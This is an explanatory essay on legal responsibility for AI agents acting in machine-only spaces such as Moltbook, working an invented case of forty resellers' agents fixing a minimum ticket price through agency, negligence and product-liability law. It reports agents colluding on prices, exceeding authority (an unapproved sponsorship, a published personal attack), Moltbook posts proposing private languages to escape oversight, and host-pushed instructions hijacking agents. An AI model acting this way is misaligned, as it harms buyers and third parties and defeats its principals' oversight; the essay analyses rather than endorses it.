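# Who is responsible when people act through AI agents in spaces only machines enter

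## How people come to act through AI agents in spaces only machines enter

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and plans and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. People use AI agents to write code, answer email, book travel and shop. These agents increasingly deal with other AI agents, and some now do so in machine-only spaces, which are forums, markets or networks where only AI agents may take part, whether or not humans may watch. An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If the AI agents of many principals together harm someone in such a space, the principals may learn of it only afterwards, or never, and nobody has settled who should be held responsible.

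Until this year the question concerned mostly hobbyists and laboratories. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the United States. The company advertises that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants "billions of Muses in a network at scale" working together. The network is still a plan, and *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) notes that it is unclear what the collaboration will entail.

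### Software that acts, and people who act for others

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, divides an AI agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and it plans each step. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back so the model can plan the next step. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. A system without this loop of planning, acting and taking in the results is not an AI agent under the study's definition.

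In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, Cohney (2026) describes how the software runs a command on the user's computer, pastes the answer back into the chat as if the user had typed it, and repeats this until the task is done. It normally asks permission before each command, but Cohney reports that many users turn these requests off because they make the tool too slow to be useful. So when an agent acts without human approval, its owner has often chosen this, which will matter in assigning blame.

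In law, "agent" has long meant a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control, such as an employee who signs contracts for a firm. An AI agent also acts for a principal, but it is not a person and has not agreed to anything. A legal agent who ignores instructions can forfeit a fee, lose a job or face a lawsuit, but nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, as Reid and colleagues point out. When an AI agent causes harm, there is no second person with their own judgement and liability between the principal and the injured party, as there normally is with a legal agent.

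### How an owner sends an AI agent to Moltbook

The best-documented machine-only space is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought on 10 March. AI agents post, comment and vote there, and humans may read. The host of a machine-only space is whoever runs it, which for Moltbook was first Schlicht and is now Meta.

Most of the AI agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. The owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. A developer is anyone who builds the model or the agent software, so an OpenClaw agent usually has at least two. The owner shapes the agent's behaviour by editing plain text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists files for operating instructions,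 the agent's persona and limits, facts about the user, long-term memory and a checklist of recurring chores.

To sign an AI agent up to Moltbook, its owner sends it a link to an instruction file on the site. The agent downloads the file, registers an account with a single automated request, and sends the owner a claim link. The owner then claims the agent by posting on X. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, recorded these steps from the homepage two days after the launch. Claiming may not be compulsory, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human as optional.

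After that, the owner doesn't need to do anything. Following the instruction file, the agent adds Moltbook to its list of tasks, and OpenClaw's scheduler, called the "heartbeat", wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent fetches the latest checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post.

Accounts differ on how often agents are told to check in. Willison copied an instruction to do so every four hours or more, while other descriptions give about 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the site's files and found that Moltbook changed the instruction from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, which explains the difference. Owners can also set a different interval, and in the experiment behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in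 Social Networks* (2026), the agents woke every 20 minutes.

The heartbeat gives the host a good deal of power over other people's software. On 8 February Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4. Around 1 March Moltbook used a new checklist to tell agents not to post merely because time had passed. Daily posts dropped by 48%, though the researchers had only four days of data after that change. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Willison warned early that if the site's owner turned malicious, or an intruder took over the site, every connected agent would fetch the new instructions and follow them.

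"Machine-only" describes who is supposed to take part, because the rule against human posting is easy to break. An owner can type the same commands by hand, as Cohney notes, and a security flaw in the site's first days let outsiders take control of agents there. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) acknowledges that researchers cannot tell whether a given account runs by itself, follows a human's directions or is a human.

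### Why the principal cannot see

People say that a principal "cannot see" what AI agents do together, and they may mean any of three things.

The space may be closed to humans. AI agents can exchange private messages, for example on Moltbook, or deal on a server whose records outsiders have no right to open. Where agents of different organisations meet, each organisation keeps its own logs, and Reid and colleagues observe that these do not form a single record by default. A principal in this position could not have watched what happened, so any complaint against them would be that they sent an AI agent into such a space at all.

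Other spaces are open to people but too fast or too large to follow. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million Moltbook posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, and on the busiest day the agents wrote 2.2 million comments. Someone who read one comment every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than a year to read that day's comments. But looking up what one's own agent wrote is a much smaller job, and software can help with it, so an owner has a weaker excuse when a space is too large to follow than when it is closed to people.

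In the remaining case, a conscientious principal could read every message and still not understand them. At present, AI agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language because their models learned from human text. Reid and colleagues warn that this is partly luck, and that models may drift towards more efficient and less legible forms of communication as developers train them to perform well as agents. Some posts on Moltbook have already proposed private languages, a few with the stated aim of escaping human oversight.

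### Who governs the space

How much anyone can do about this depends on who sets the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two AI agents in them share.

In the simplest arrangement, one organisation governs every agent, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a market for 69 of its employees where only AI agents could trade. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals with no human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

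Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which a weaker model acted for about half the participants. The weaker model got worse prices. For example, it sold a broken bicycle for $38, while the stronger model sold the same bicycle for $65. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. The people represented by the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, even in a friendly market among colleagues, run by a single company that held every record. Principals in less orderly markets are unlikely to be better at noticing.

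In the next setting, several organisations send AI agents into a shared environment under agreed rules or the rules of a company that runs it. Sellers, for example, use pricing software to compete on Amazon's marketplace. Each seller controls only its own software, while Amazon controls the terms of entry. Finally, in open environments, AI agents meet strangers over public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them. Any order there comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

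Moltbook falls between the last two settings. Its host sets limits and can change every agent's checklist. But most participants are unvetted members of the public, and Reid and colleagues place users who cannot be relied on to keep to the terms in the open setting. Their study addresses organisations and does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, which a network of Muses would multiply.

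### Forty ticket resellers

The competing views are easier to compare when applied to one invented case. Forty small ticket resellers each send an AI agent to a machine-only forum to exchange tips. The agents settle on a common minimum price. No reseller reads the forum. Buyers overpay by $200,000 in total, an average of $5,000 per reseller.

If the forty resellers had met and agreed on the same minimum price, anyone would recognise a price-fixing cartel. But in the forum, no human proposed or accepted a price. No AI agent could have caused the loss alone, because a reseller who raised prices while thirty-nine competitors did not would mainly have lost customers. Reid and colleagues expect failures like this when the agents of rival organisations share an environment. One they list is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software ends up keeping prices high without any human agreement.

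### Blame, liability and attribution

To ask who is "responsible" for the $200,000 is to ask several things at once. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Legal liability concerns whom a court can order to pay. Attribution is a matter of fact: establishing which AI agent did an act and for which principal. (Reid and colleagues use the word more broadly, for tracing the causes of an outcome.)

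Questions of blame, proof and payment can have different answers. A reseller who suspected what was going on and preferred not to look may deserve blame even if nobody can prove it in court. Another who took every sensible precaution may owe money without deserving any blame. Even a perfect log showing whose agent first suggested the minimum price would leave open whether that agent's principal should pay more than the thirty-nine whose agents went along, but it would make it possible to bring a claim at all. Two proposals are meant to make such claims possible. An agent ID is an identifier attached to an AI agent that others can check and that may lead back to its principal. Registration means entering the agent and its responsible person in a record kept by a public or shared body.

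Liability comes in several forms. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, so a negligence claim against a reseller would depend on what a careful reseller would have expected and done. Strict liability applies whether or not the reseller took care. Vicarious liability holds someone liable for another person's wrong because of their relationship, even if they were not at fault themselves, as employers are for their employees. Under joint and several liability, the injured person may recover the whole loss from any one of those liable, so the ticket buyers could collect all $200,000 from a single reseller, who would then have to seek the others' shares from them.

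The general law of negligence and contract still applies to a person who causes harm through an AI agent, as it would if they used any other tool. Anthropic's statement after its market experiment that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong if it means that no law applies. But there is no agreement on how the existing rules apply to AI agents, especially on who should be held responsible under them.

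The obvious candidate is the principal, here each reseller, who chose to send an AI agent and received the higher price. Another is the developer, who built the model or the software and so shaped how it behaves among competitors. A third is the host, which ran the forum, wrote its rules and was better placed than any reseller to watch all forty agents at once. Some writers would hold the AI agent itself responsible, but it would need legal standing and its own money before a judgment against it could pay anyone. Finally, a court could hold all the participants liable together, on the ground that the forty agents jointly caused the loss. One company can occupy more than one of these positions. Meta, for example, has owned Moltbook since March and has offered its own AI agent since September.

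## The view that the person who sent the agent answers for it

When forty AI agents settle on a minimum ticket price, the buyers would first think of suing the resellers who sent them. Courts have spent centuries deciding when one person is responsible for what another did on their behalf.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the best short case for holding the people behind an AI agent responsible in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a person who acts through one might escape any rule that requires an intention. They propose that the law look to the human beings behind the program, who are "always the real parties in interest".

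Ayres and Balkin propose that when a legal rule requires intent, courts should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under other rules, courts would compare conduct with an external standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Courts already use both methods. They treat someone who knows that an act is substantially certain to injure another person as having intended the injury, and they read a contract as a reasonable person would, even if one side privately meant something else.

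They also explain why software should not benefit from the gentler rules that protect people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person who made threats online had some understanding that the statements were threatening. Without that requirement, people might censor their own lawful speech for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no liberty to protect and will not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

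On this view, using an AI agent instead of a human should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a firm's software does the work of a trustee, the firm owes its clients the care a trustee would owe them.

Ayres and Balkin, though, define the people behind the software broadly, to include everyone who designs, trains, offers or uses AI. In their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, most of the duties fall on the companies that build the models. A user's main duty is to check damaging claims before publishing them. Their essay therefore strongly supports the claim that some human must answer for what an agent does, but supports less strongly the claim that this should be the sender.

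### How agency law would treat an AI agent

The main American rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A restatement is a scholarly summary of judge-made law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

Under section 1.01, an agency relationship arises when one person shows that they want another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. An owner who installs OpenClaw, writes its instruction files and sends it to a forum has done the principal's part, but the software cannot agree to anything. It is also not a person in law. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement requires principals and agents to be persons, which means individuals, organisations, governments or other bodies that can hold rights and obligations. So the owner of an AI agent is not, strictly speaking, its principal in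 law, and the rest of agency law could apply only by analogy. The analogy is still worth following rule by rule, because some rules fit AI agents much better than others.

A legal agent has **actual authority** to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who at 3 p.m. hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over $100 and $75 services. The assistant probably had actual authority to do this, because the job was urgent and the boss set no price limit.

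People instruct AI agents in much the same way, with a goal and few details. A court could ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same words. It could not ask what the software believed, and Kolt points out that finding out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. The analogy fails when the assistant exceeds the principal's limits. In a variant from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the principal sets a limit of $100, and the assistant spends $150 and owes the principal the difference. An AI agent has no money to repay the $50, so the loss stays with the owner unless the courier or the developer agrees to bear it.

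**Apparent authority** protects the other side of a deal. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal did. A company that gives an employee the title "VP of Operations" and business cards to match may have to honour a large contract the employee signs, even if the company had privately forbidden the deal. An owner who gives an AI agent access to a shopping account with a saved card sends shops a similar signal. Riedl and Desai mention an AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The shop had no way of knowing that the owner would object.

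In a machine-only space, the other side is also software and has no beliefs for a court to examine, so the court would have to ask what the people behind that software could reasonably have assumed. When the owner of an AI agent on Moltbook claims it by posting on X, the post publicly signals that the agent may write on Moltbook on the owner's behalf, but hardly that the agent may agree on prices.

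An owner can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call **ratification**. The approval can be silent, as when someone learns of a deal and keeps the benefit. But people normally have to know what they are approving, so an owner who reads the log on Tuesday and leaves the arrangement running until Friday has probably ratified it, while one who never checks what the agent did will rarely ratify anything.

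These rules matter most for contracts. For torts, which are civil wrongs such as fraud or careless injury, section 7.04 makes a principal liable for what a legal agent does with actual authority and for what the principal later ratifies. By analogy, an owner who tells an AI agent to spread lies about a competitor would be liable for them. The section is much less useful when the AI agent does something its owner did not foresee.

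Section 7.05 covers a principal's own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver knowing the driver always drives blindfolded. An owner who gives an AI agent a credit card, turns off its permission requests (as Cohney found many users do) and never checks on it takes a similar risk, though with less warning of what might go wrong. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which may be hard to show when many AI agents produce it together.

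This rule does not depend on the software's consent. An Arizona court adopted an earlier version, reproduced in *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (AZ Common Law Causes of Action, 2011), that covers the careless use of "improper persons or instrumentalities" in work that could harm others. An instrumentality is a tool, so a court could hold an owner liable for carelessly choosing an AI agent without first deciding whether the software is an agent in any legal sense.

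Vicarious liability is harsher because the employer need not have been careless. Under section 7.07, an employer must pay for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and conduct under the employer's control, but not independent conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, which concerned an employee's careless driving on a work trip, an Arizona court asked whether the conduct furthered the employer's purposes and whether the employer controlled it or had the right to.

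It is unclear how to apply a test about an employee's intentions to software. Geistfeld (2024) describes the dominant American version, in which misconduct falls outside the scope of employment if the employee's motives were wholly personal. An AI agent has no personal motives, so perhaps nothing it does can fall outside that scope. But if it has no intentions at all, it never intends to serve its owner either, and perhaps everything it does independently is outside the scope. To choose between these readings, a court would have to attribute a purpose to the software, as Ayres and Balkin recommend. An AI agent that raises its owner's prices would then look like an employee serving the business.

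### Contracts that no human read

Legislatures have already settled part of the problem for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law for American states, and Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version. It allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no human knew what the software was doing or looked at the terms. If the traders in Anthropic's office market had been strangers in Connecticut, the man whose AI agent bought him a snowboard he already owned could not have cancelled the purchase merely by showing that he had never seen the deal.

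The provision makes such a contract possible. It leaves other questions, such as what should happen after an obvious pricing error, to the rest of contract law.

Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with a legal agent, and principals would lose the benefit of having one. The same is true of AI agents, which is a good reason to be strict with the person who sent the software. Some businesses accept responsibility without a court order. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who used AI for customer service and honoured the wrong prices it quoted.

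Payment systems soften the rule for ordinary shoppers. Riedl and Desai note that when an AI agent buys the wrong item or pays too much, the bank or card company can often reverse the payment. That could help the man with two snowboards, but it doesn't help people whom AI agents harm by exchanging information, because there is no payment to reverse.

Companies may also have to stand by what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl discuss, an airline's chatbot promised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline liable. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a business whose chatbot deals with customers should expect them to rule the same way. The case is less helpful for machine-only spaces, because the airline's chatbot dealt with a human customer who knew whose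 it was, while the ticket buyers never dealt with the AI agents in the forum and did not know the forum existed.

### Applying agency law, or only borrowing from it

Desai and Riedl think applying agency law directly to software is a mistake. They would instead use that law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. One of their reasons is consent. The other is that agency law controls legal agents largely through the threat of penalties, which does not deter software.

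Without those penalties, third parties lose some protection too. If a legal agent hides that they are acting for someone else, the other side can hold the legal agent personally to the contract, which gives legal agents a reason to disclose whom they represent. An AI agent that conceals its owner cannot be a party to the contract, so the other side has nobody to sue until someone traces the owner.

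The case for making the sender pay rests partly on the AI agent working for the sender, so it is weaker wherever somebody else's instructions take priority. A legal agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that provides the AI agent has a deal with the seller. They point to OpenAI's published rules from February 2025, which required its models to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. On Moltbook, the host can also change what thousands of AI agents do by editing a checklist.

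One reply is that the injured person has no reason to care whether the AI agent consented. Consent explains why a legal agent owes duties to a principal, but the principal's duty to outsiders has a different basis. Kolt finds that basis in the work of the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who argues that a person who chooses to do business through someone else should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. People who do business through software make much the same choice.

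In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who must answer for its conduct. They would let courts treat a system's actions as intentional for particular legal purposes without giving it rights or standing. If they are right, the missing consent is no reason to excuse the person who sent the agent.

This reply works better for some rules than for others. Courts can sensibly borrow the rules that protect outsiders who rely on a principal's representative, because outsiders need the same protection when the representative is software. Courts have less reason to borrow rules that work by making legal agents afraid of being sued.

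English lawyers have reached a similar position without relying much on agency. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a draft on AI harms. According to Ashurst's *AI*, the draft highlighted that AI has no separate legal personality. This makes vicarious liability awkward to apply, because it makes one person answer for another person's wrong. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the final statement still concluded that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the final version says more than the draft did about non-delegable duties, which a person still owes after handing the work to someone else. A court could therefore enforce these duties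 against the user of an AI agent without treating the software as an employee.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that the law must be able to trace an AI agent's actions to a human. But AI agents make many decisions that no human "conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and they doubt that suing the human afterwards will do enough to change such decisions.

### Employee, contractor, animal or tool

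If courts reason by analogy, the outcome depends heavily on which analogy they choose. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), Lior argues that the law on agents and employees suits AI better than the law on products or animals.

The usual test of employment is whether the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a store clerk, who works as the owner instructs, with an electrician, who sets the fee and does the repair in their own way with their own tools. An OpenClaw agent resembles both. Its owner can rewrite its instructions, change when it wakes up and shut it down at any time, which is more control than a shopkeeper has over a clerk. But most owners understand little about how the agent does its work, just as most shopkeepers understand little about how an electrician does theirs.

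Whether an AI agent is treated like an employee or an independent contractor matters to anyone it harms. Employers pay for an employee's torts even if they took every precaution. People who hire an independent contractor generally pay only if they were careless themselves, for example in choosing the contractor, or if they owed a non-delegable duty.

A legal test based on control could also reward owners for giving it up. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that if autonomy reduces a principal's liability, people could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". An owner who turned off the permission requests would then face less liability than one who left them on. The wording of section 7.07 partly answers this concern, because the *right* to control the work is enough, and owners keep that right whether or not they use it. Courts could also treat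 turning off the safeguards as careless supervision.

Animals, like AI agents, act by themselves and own nothing, but the law on animals is only a partial guide to liability for AI agents. In many places, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, while a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew that the dog was dangerous. Under the dog rule, an AI agent's first victim might recover nothing unless the owner had been careless. An AI agent's record is also a poor guide to its future behaviour if the developer replaces the underlying model every few months. The law on animals has little to offer on deals and prices, because animals do not negotiate for their owners.

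The remaining option is to treat the agent as a tool, as the Restatement already treats computer programs. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took the same approach in August 2026, in a case about Perplexity's web browser, which has an AI system that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the federal law against unauthorised computer access. The court treated the human user as the person accessing Amazon and the software as the means, according to internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*.

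Treating the AI agent as a tool is less harsh on senders than it first appears. Whatever the agent does becomes the sender's own act, but people are not automatically liable for everything their tools do. internetcases concludes from the case that liability still requires a link between the machine's action and something a human chose to do. A sender who had no idea what the agent was doing could argue that they chose very little, and the injured person would then have to prove negligence. Of the four comparisons, the tool is the closest to current law, and it makes the sender pay less often than the employee comparison does.

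### When an AI agent joins a group

Even if a court extended the rule on employees to AI agents, the sender could still argue that joining a group of strangers was not part of the agent's job.

This would be a weak argument for most owners on Moltbook, who sent their AI agents there themselves, and for the ticket resellers. Suppose a reseller sent an employee to a trade fair to swap tips, and over lunch the employee agreed a minimum price with competitors. The agreement would have come out of the assigned work and served the reseller's business, so the reseller could hardly call it a private detour. The traditional legal word for such a detour is a "frolic". In an article from 2000, which Kolt quotes, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin was confident that outside science fiction a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt replies that such remarks predate today's AI agents,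 and that there is limited but growing evidence of AI systems pursuing something like their own interests.

The case is harder when an owner tells an AI agent to sell tickets at a good price and the agent on its own finds the forum where other sellers' software is talking. The owner didn't choose the forum and may not know it exists. But looking for price information is a normal part of selling, and the test in section 7.07 depends on the employee's work and purpose, not on whether the employer knew where the employee had gone. The owner's ignorance would matter more in a negligence case, where a court would ask what precautions a careful person would have taken.

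Explicitly forbidding an agent to do something gives its owner only limited protection. A legal agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions, but owes that duty to the principal, not to third parties. Employers cannot escape vicarious liability by telling their employees not to commit torts, or every employer would do so. A ban would, however, be good evidence that the owner had taken care.

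Agency law is less helpful about the rest of the group. Under section 3.15, a legal agent with the authority to do so may appoint a subagent, who also acts for the principal. Kolt notes that an early AI agent called AutoGPT could already create other AI agents to help it, and it might be fair to make an owner answer for those too. But the other thirty-nine AI agents in the ticket forum have principals of their own, so they are not one reseller's helpers.

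### One reseller's liability

One of the forty told her AI agent to join the forum, pick up useful tips and sell her tickets at the best price it could get. She turned off the permission requests and never read the forum. Her customers overpaid by $5,000.

She probably did not authorise price-fixing, because a sensible assistant would not take "the best price" as permission to make an illegal agreement with competitors. The customers could argue that she authorised each step, since she had asked the agent to read tips and set her own prices. But each step is innocent on its own, so they would struggle to say which one was the wrongful act.

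Apparent authority does not help the customers either, because they bought tickets from her and did not rely on anything the AI agent said in the forum. She also has not ratified the arrangement, at least until somebody complains and she looks into it. If she then leaves the minimum price in place, her position becomes much worse. A court might also treat what her AI agent "knew" about the arrangement as her own knowledge, as it can with a legal agent.

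A negligence claim is more promising. She could have added one line to the instruction file forbidding any discussion of prices with competitors, and asked for a weekly summary of what the AI agent had posted. Both precautions would have taken little effort, and a court may well think that a careful reseller would have taken them. But her customers would still have to show that she should have expected something like this. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is the only kind her customers suffered.

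Vicarious liability would avoid the argument about whether she took enough care. If an employee had made the same arrangement in the course of the job, she would be liable even if she had forbidden it. Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should gain by replacing a person with software suggests that she should be liable for the AI agent too. Fairness to her customers strongly supports this, because she kept the $5,000 and they had no say in whether she used an employee or a program. But a court would have to extend a rule about wrongs committed by people to software, and if it regarded the AI agent as a tool, the customers would probably have to prove negligence instead.

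Even if the court extended the rule, it would make her responsible only for her own AI agent. Her customers could recover their $5,000 from her. The customers of the other thirty-nine resellers, who lost $195,000 between them, would need another reason to make her pay.

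## The view that those who build the agent or run the space answer

The reseller sent an AI agent to the forum, but she did not train the model that agreed to a minimum price or run the forum where this happened. Other people did those things, and on a rival view they should be held responsible for the result.

The case against the developer starts with the agent's training, which an owner cannot inspect. She can read her agent's instruction files and change its permissions, but the training shapes what the agent does when her instructions don't cover a situation, such as a competitor's software suggesting a price. If thirty of the forty resellers use one company's model, all thirty agents share any tendency to agree to such suggestions. Each reseller sees at most her own agent's behaviour, while the developer can test for the tendency and try to train it away. The developer also chooses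 the default permissions and decides how easily a user can turn them off.

These are reasons to think that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than owners can. An injured person could sue a developer for negligence or argue that the software was a defective product.

### When software is a defective product

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. American product liability law was written for physical goods. The Restatement applies to "tangible personal property", as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*, and courts disagree about how far product liability extends to software. Where it applies, a claim about bad design usually depends on whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. This test is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

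The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so harm from earlier AI agents remains under national rules based on a 1985 directive.

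Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Three of the factors a court must consider are directly relevant to AI agents in machine-only spaces. The first is reasonably foreseeable use. If a developer advertises that an agent can negotiate, negotiation is a foreseeable use. The second is the foreseeable effect of other products that people will connect to this one, which could include other people's AI agents. The third is any ability to keep learning after the sale. An OpenClaw agent keeps adding to its own memory file, so it may behave differently in June than it did in January.

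Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates that are still under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs the model on its own servers and replaces it every few months could therefore still be liable for a later defect. The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

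The directive does almost nothing for the ticket buyers, though, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as an inflated price. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude much of the software that hobbyists use to build AI agents.

### What a reasonable AI agent would have to do

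A court needs a standard for deciding whether a design was good enough, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes one called the "Reasonable Agent." The standard draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together, rather than merely side by side, when their plans fit together, they respond to one another, and each knows the joint plan. AI agents imitate this well enough for users to trust them as they would trust a colleague. The danger comes when the software is doing something else while the user still believes they share a plan.

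The standard would require developers to build four safeguards into the product. Before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves substantial money or has legal consequences, the agent must describe the action and get approval. When the agent gives advice that someone may rely on, the interface must show the sources and how uncertain the advice is. During long tasks, the system must periodically check that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example through an outside checker or a permission that expires. Whoever controls the logging must keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If those records are missing, a court could presume that they would have counted against the party that should have kept them.

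A judge can check whether a product has these features without assessing how a neural network reached its output. To decide who is liable, the judge would look at the step that caused the harm and ask whether the log connects it to something the user wanted, whether the user had granted the necessary permissions, and whether the step was risky enough to require confirmation.

Yao works through four cases. In the simplest, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he then spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to a customer who hires an independent contractor, because he set the goal and the software chose the means. The developer or provider may be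 liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the man had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If an interface presents invented decisions as real ones it has retrieved, its developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labels them as unverified and the lawyers cite them anyway, the lawyers bear most of the blame.

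Yao bases another case on lawsuits against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play companions. In it, a companion gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, although the user never asked for this. No chain of steps in the log connects the harm to the user's wishes. Yao calls this a "computational frolic" and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design that let the software depart so far from what the user wanted.

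In the last case, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the coding site GitHub and write a blog. The operator did not read the attack before it appeared. The operator's share of responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer may still bear the main liability if the software could publish damaging claims about someone without review.

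These answers place less responsibility on users than the employee rule would, since the owner of an OpenClaw agent keeps the right to control its work. The comparison with an independent contractor fits a customer who buys a closed service much better than a hobbyist who configures the software. Yao partly allows for this, since a user who makes an informed choice to let an agent run unattended may bear more of the fault. Even then, permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing defamatory claims about a stranger.

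Nobody has tested the standard on real judgments or real users. Yao concedes that people may get used to approving whatever appears on the screen and that the companies most likely to be sued also control the best evidence.

The safeguards have a further weakness in the ticket forum. Most are designed to catch an AI agent that departs from its owner's plan, and the reseller's agent did not. She asked for the best price, so a periodic check against her goal would find nothing wrong. The requirement to ask for confirmation might catch the agreement on a minimum price because it affects third parties, but almost every post in a forum affects them too. If the software asked about every post, she would soon stop reading the requests. If it asked only before payments, it would miss the cartel. The developer would have to foresee this problem and make the agent stop before it discussed future prices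 with competitors.

### Tracing fault back through the software

The Reasonable Agent standard concentrates on one user and one AI agent, while Mukherjee and Chang address harm that passes through several systems. In their example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot creates a team of ScraperBots that copy large quantities of protected material. The bots cannot be sued. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and knew nothing about the copying. The developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses. Each human has a plausible defence, although the copying would not have happened without their choices.

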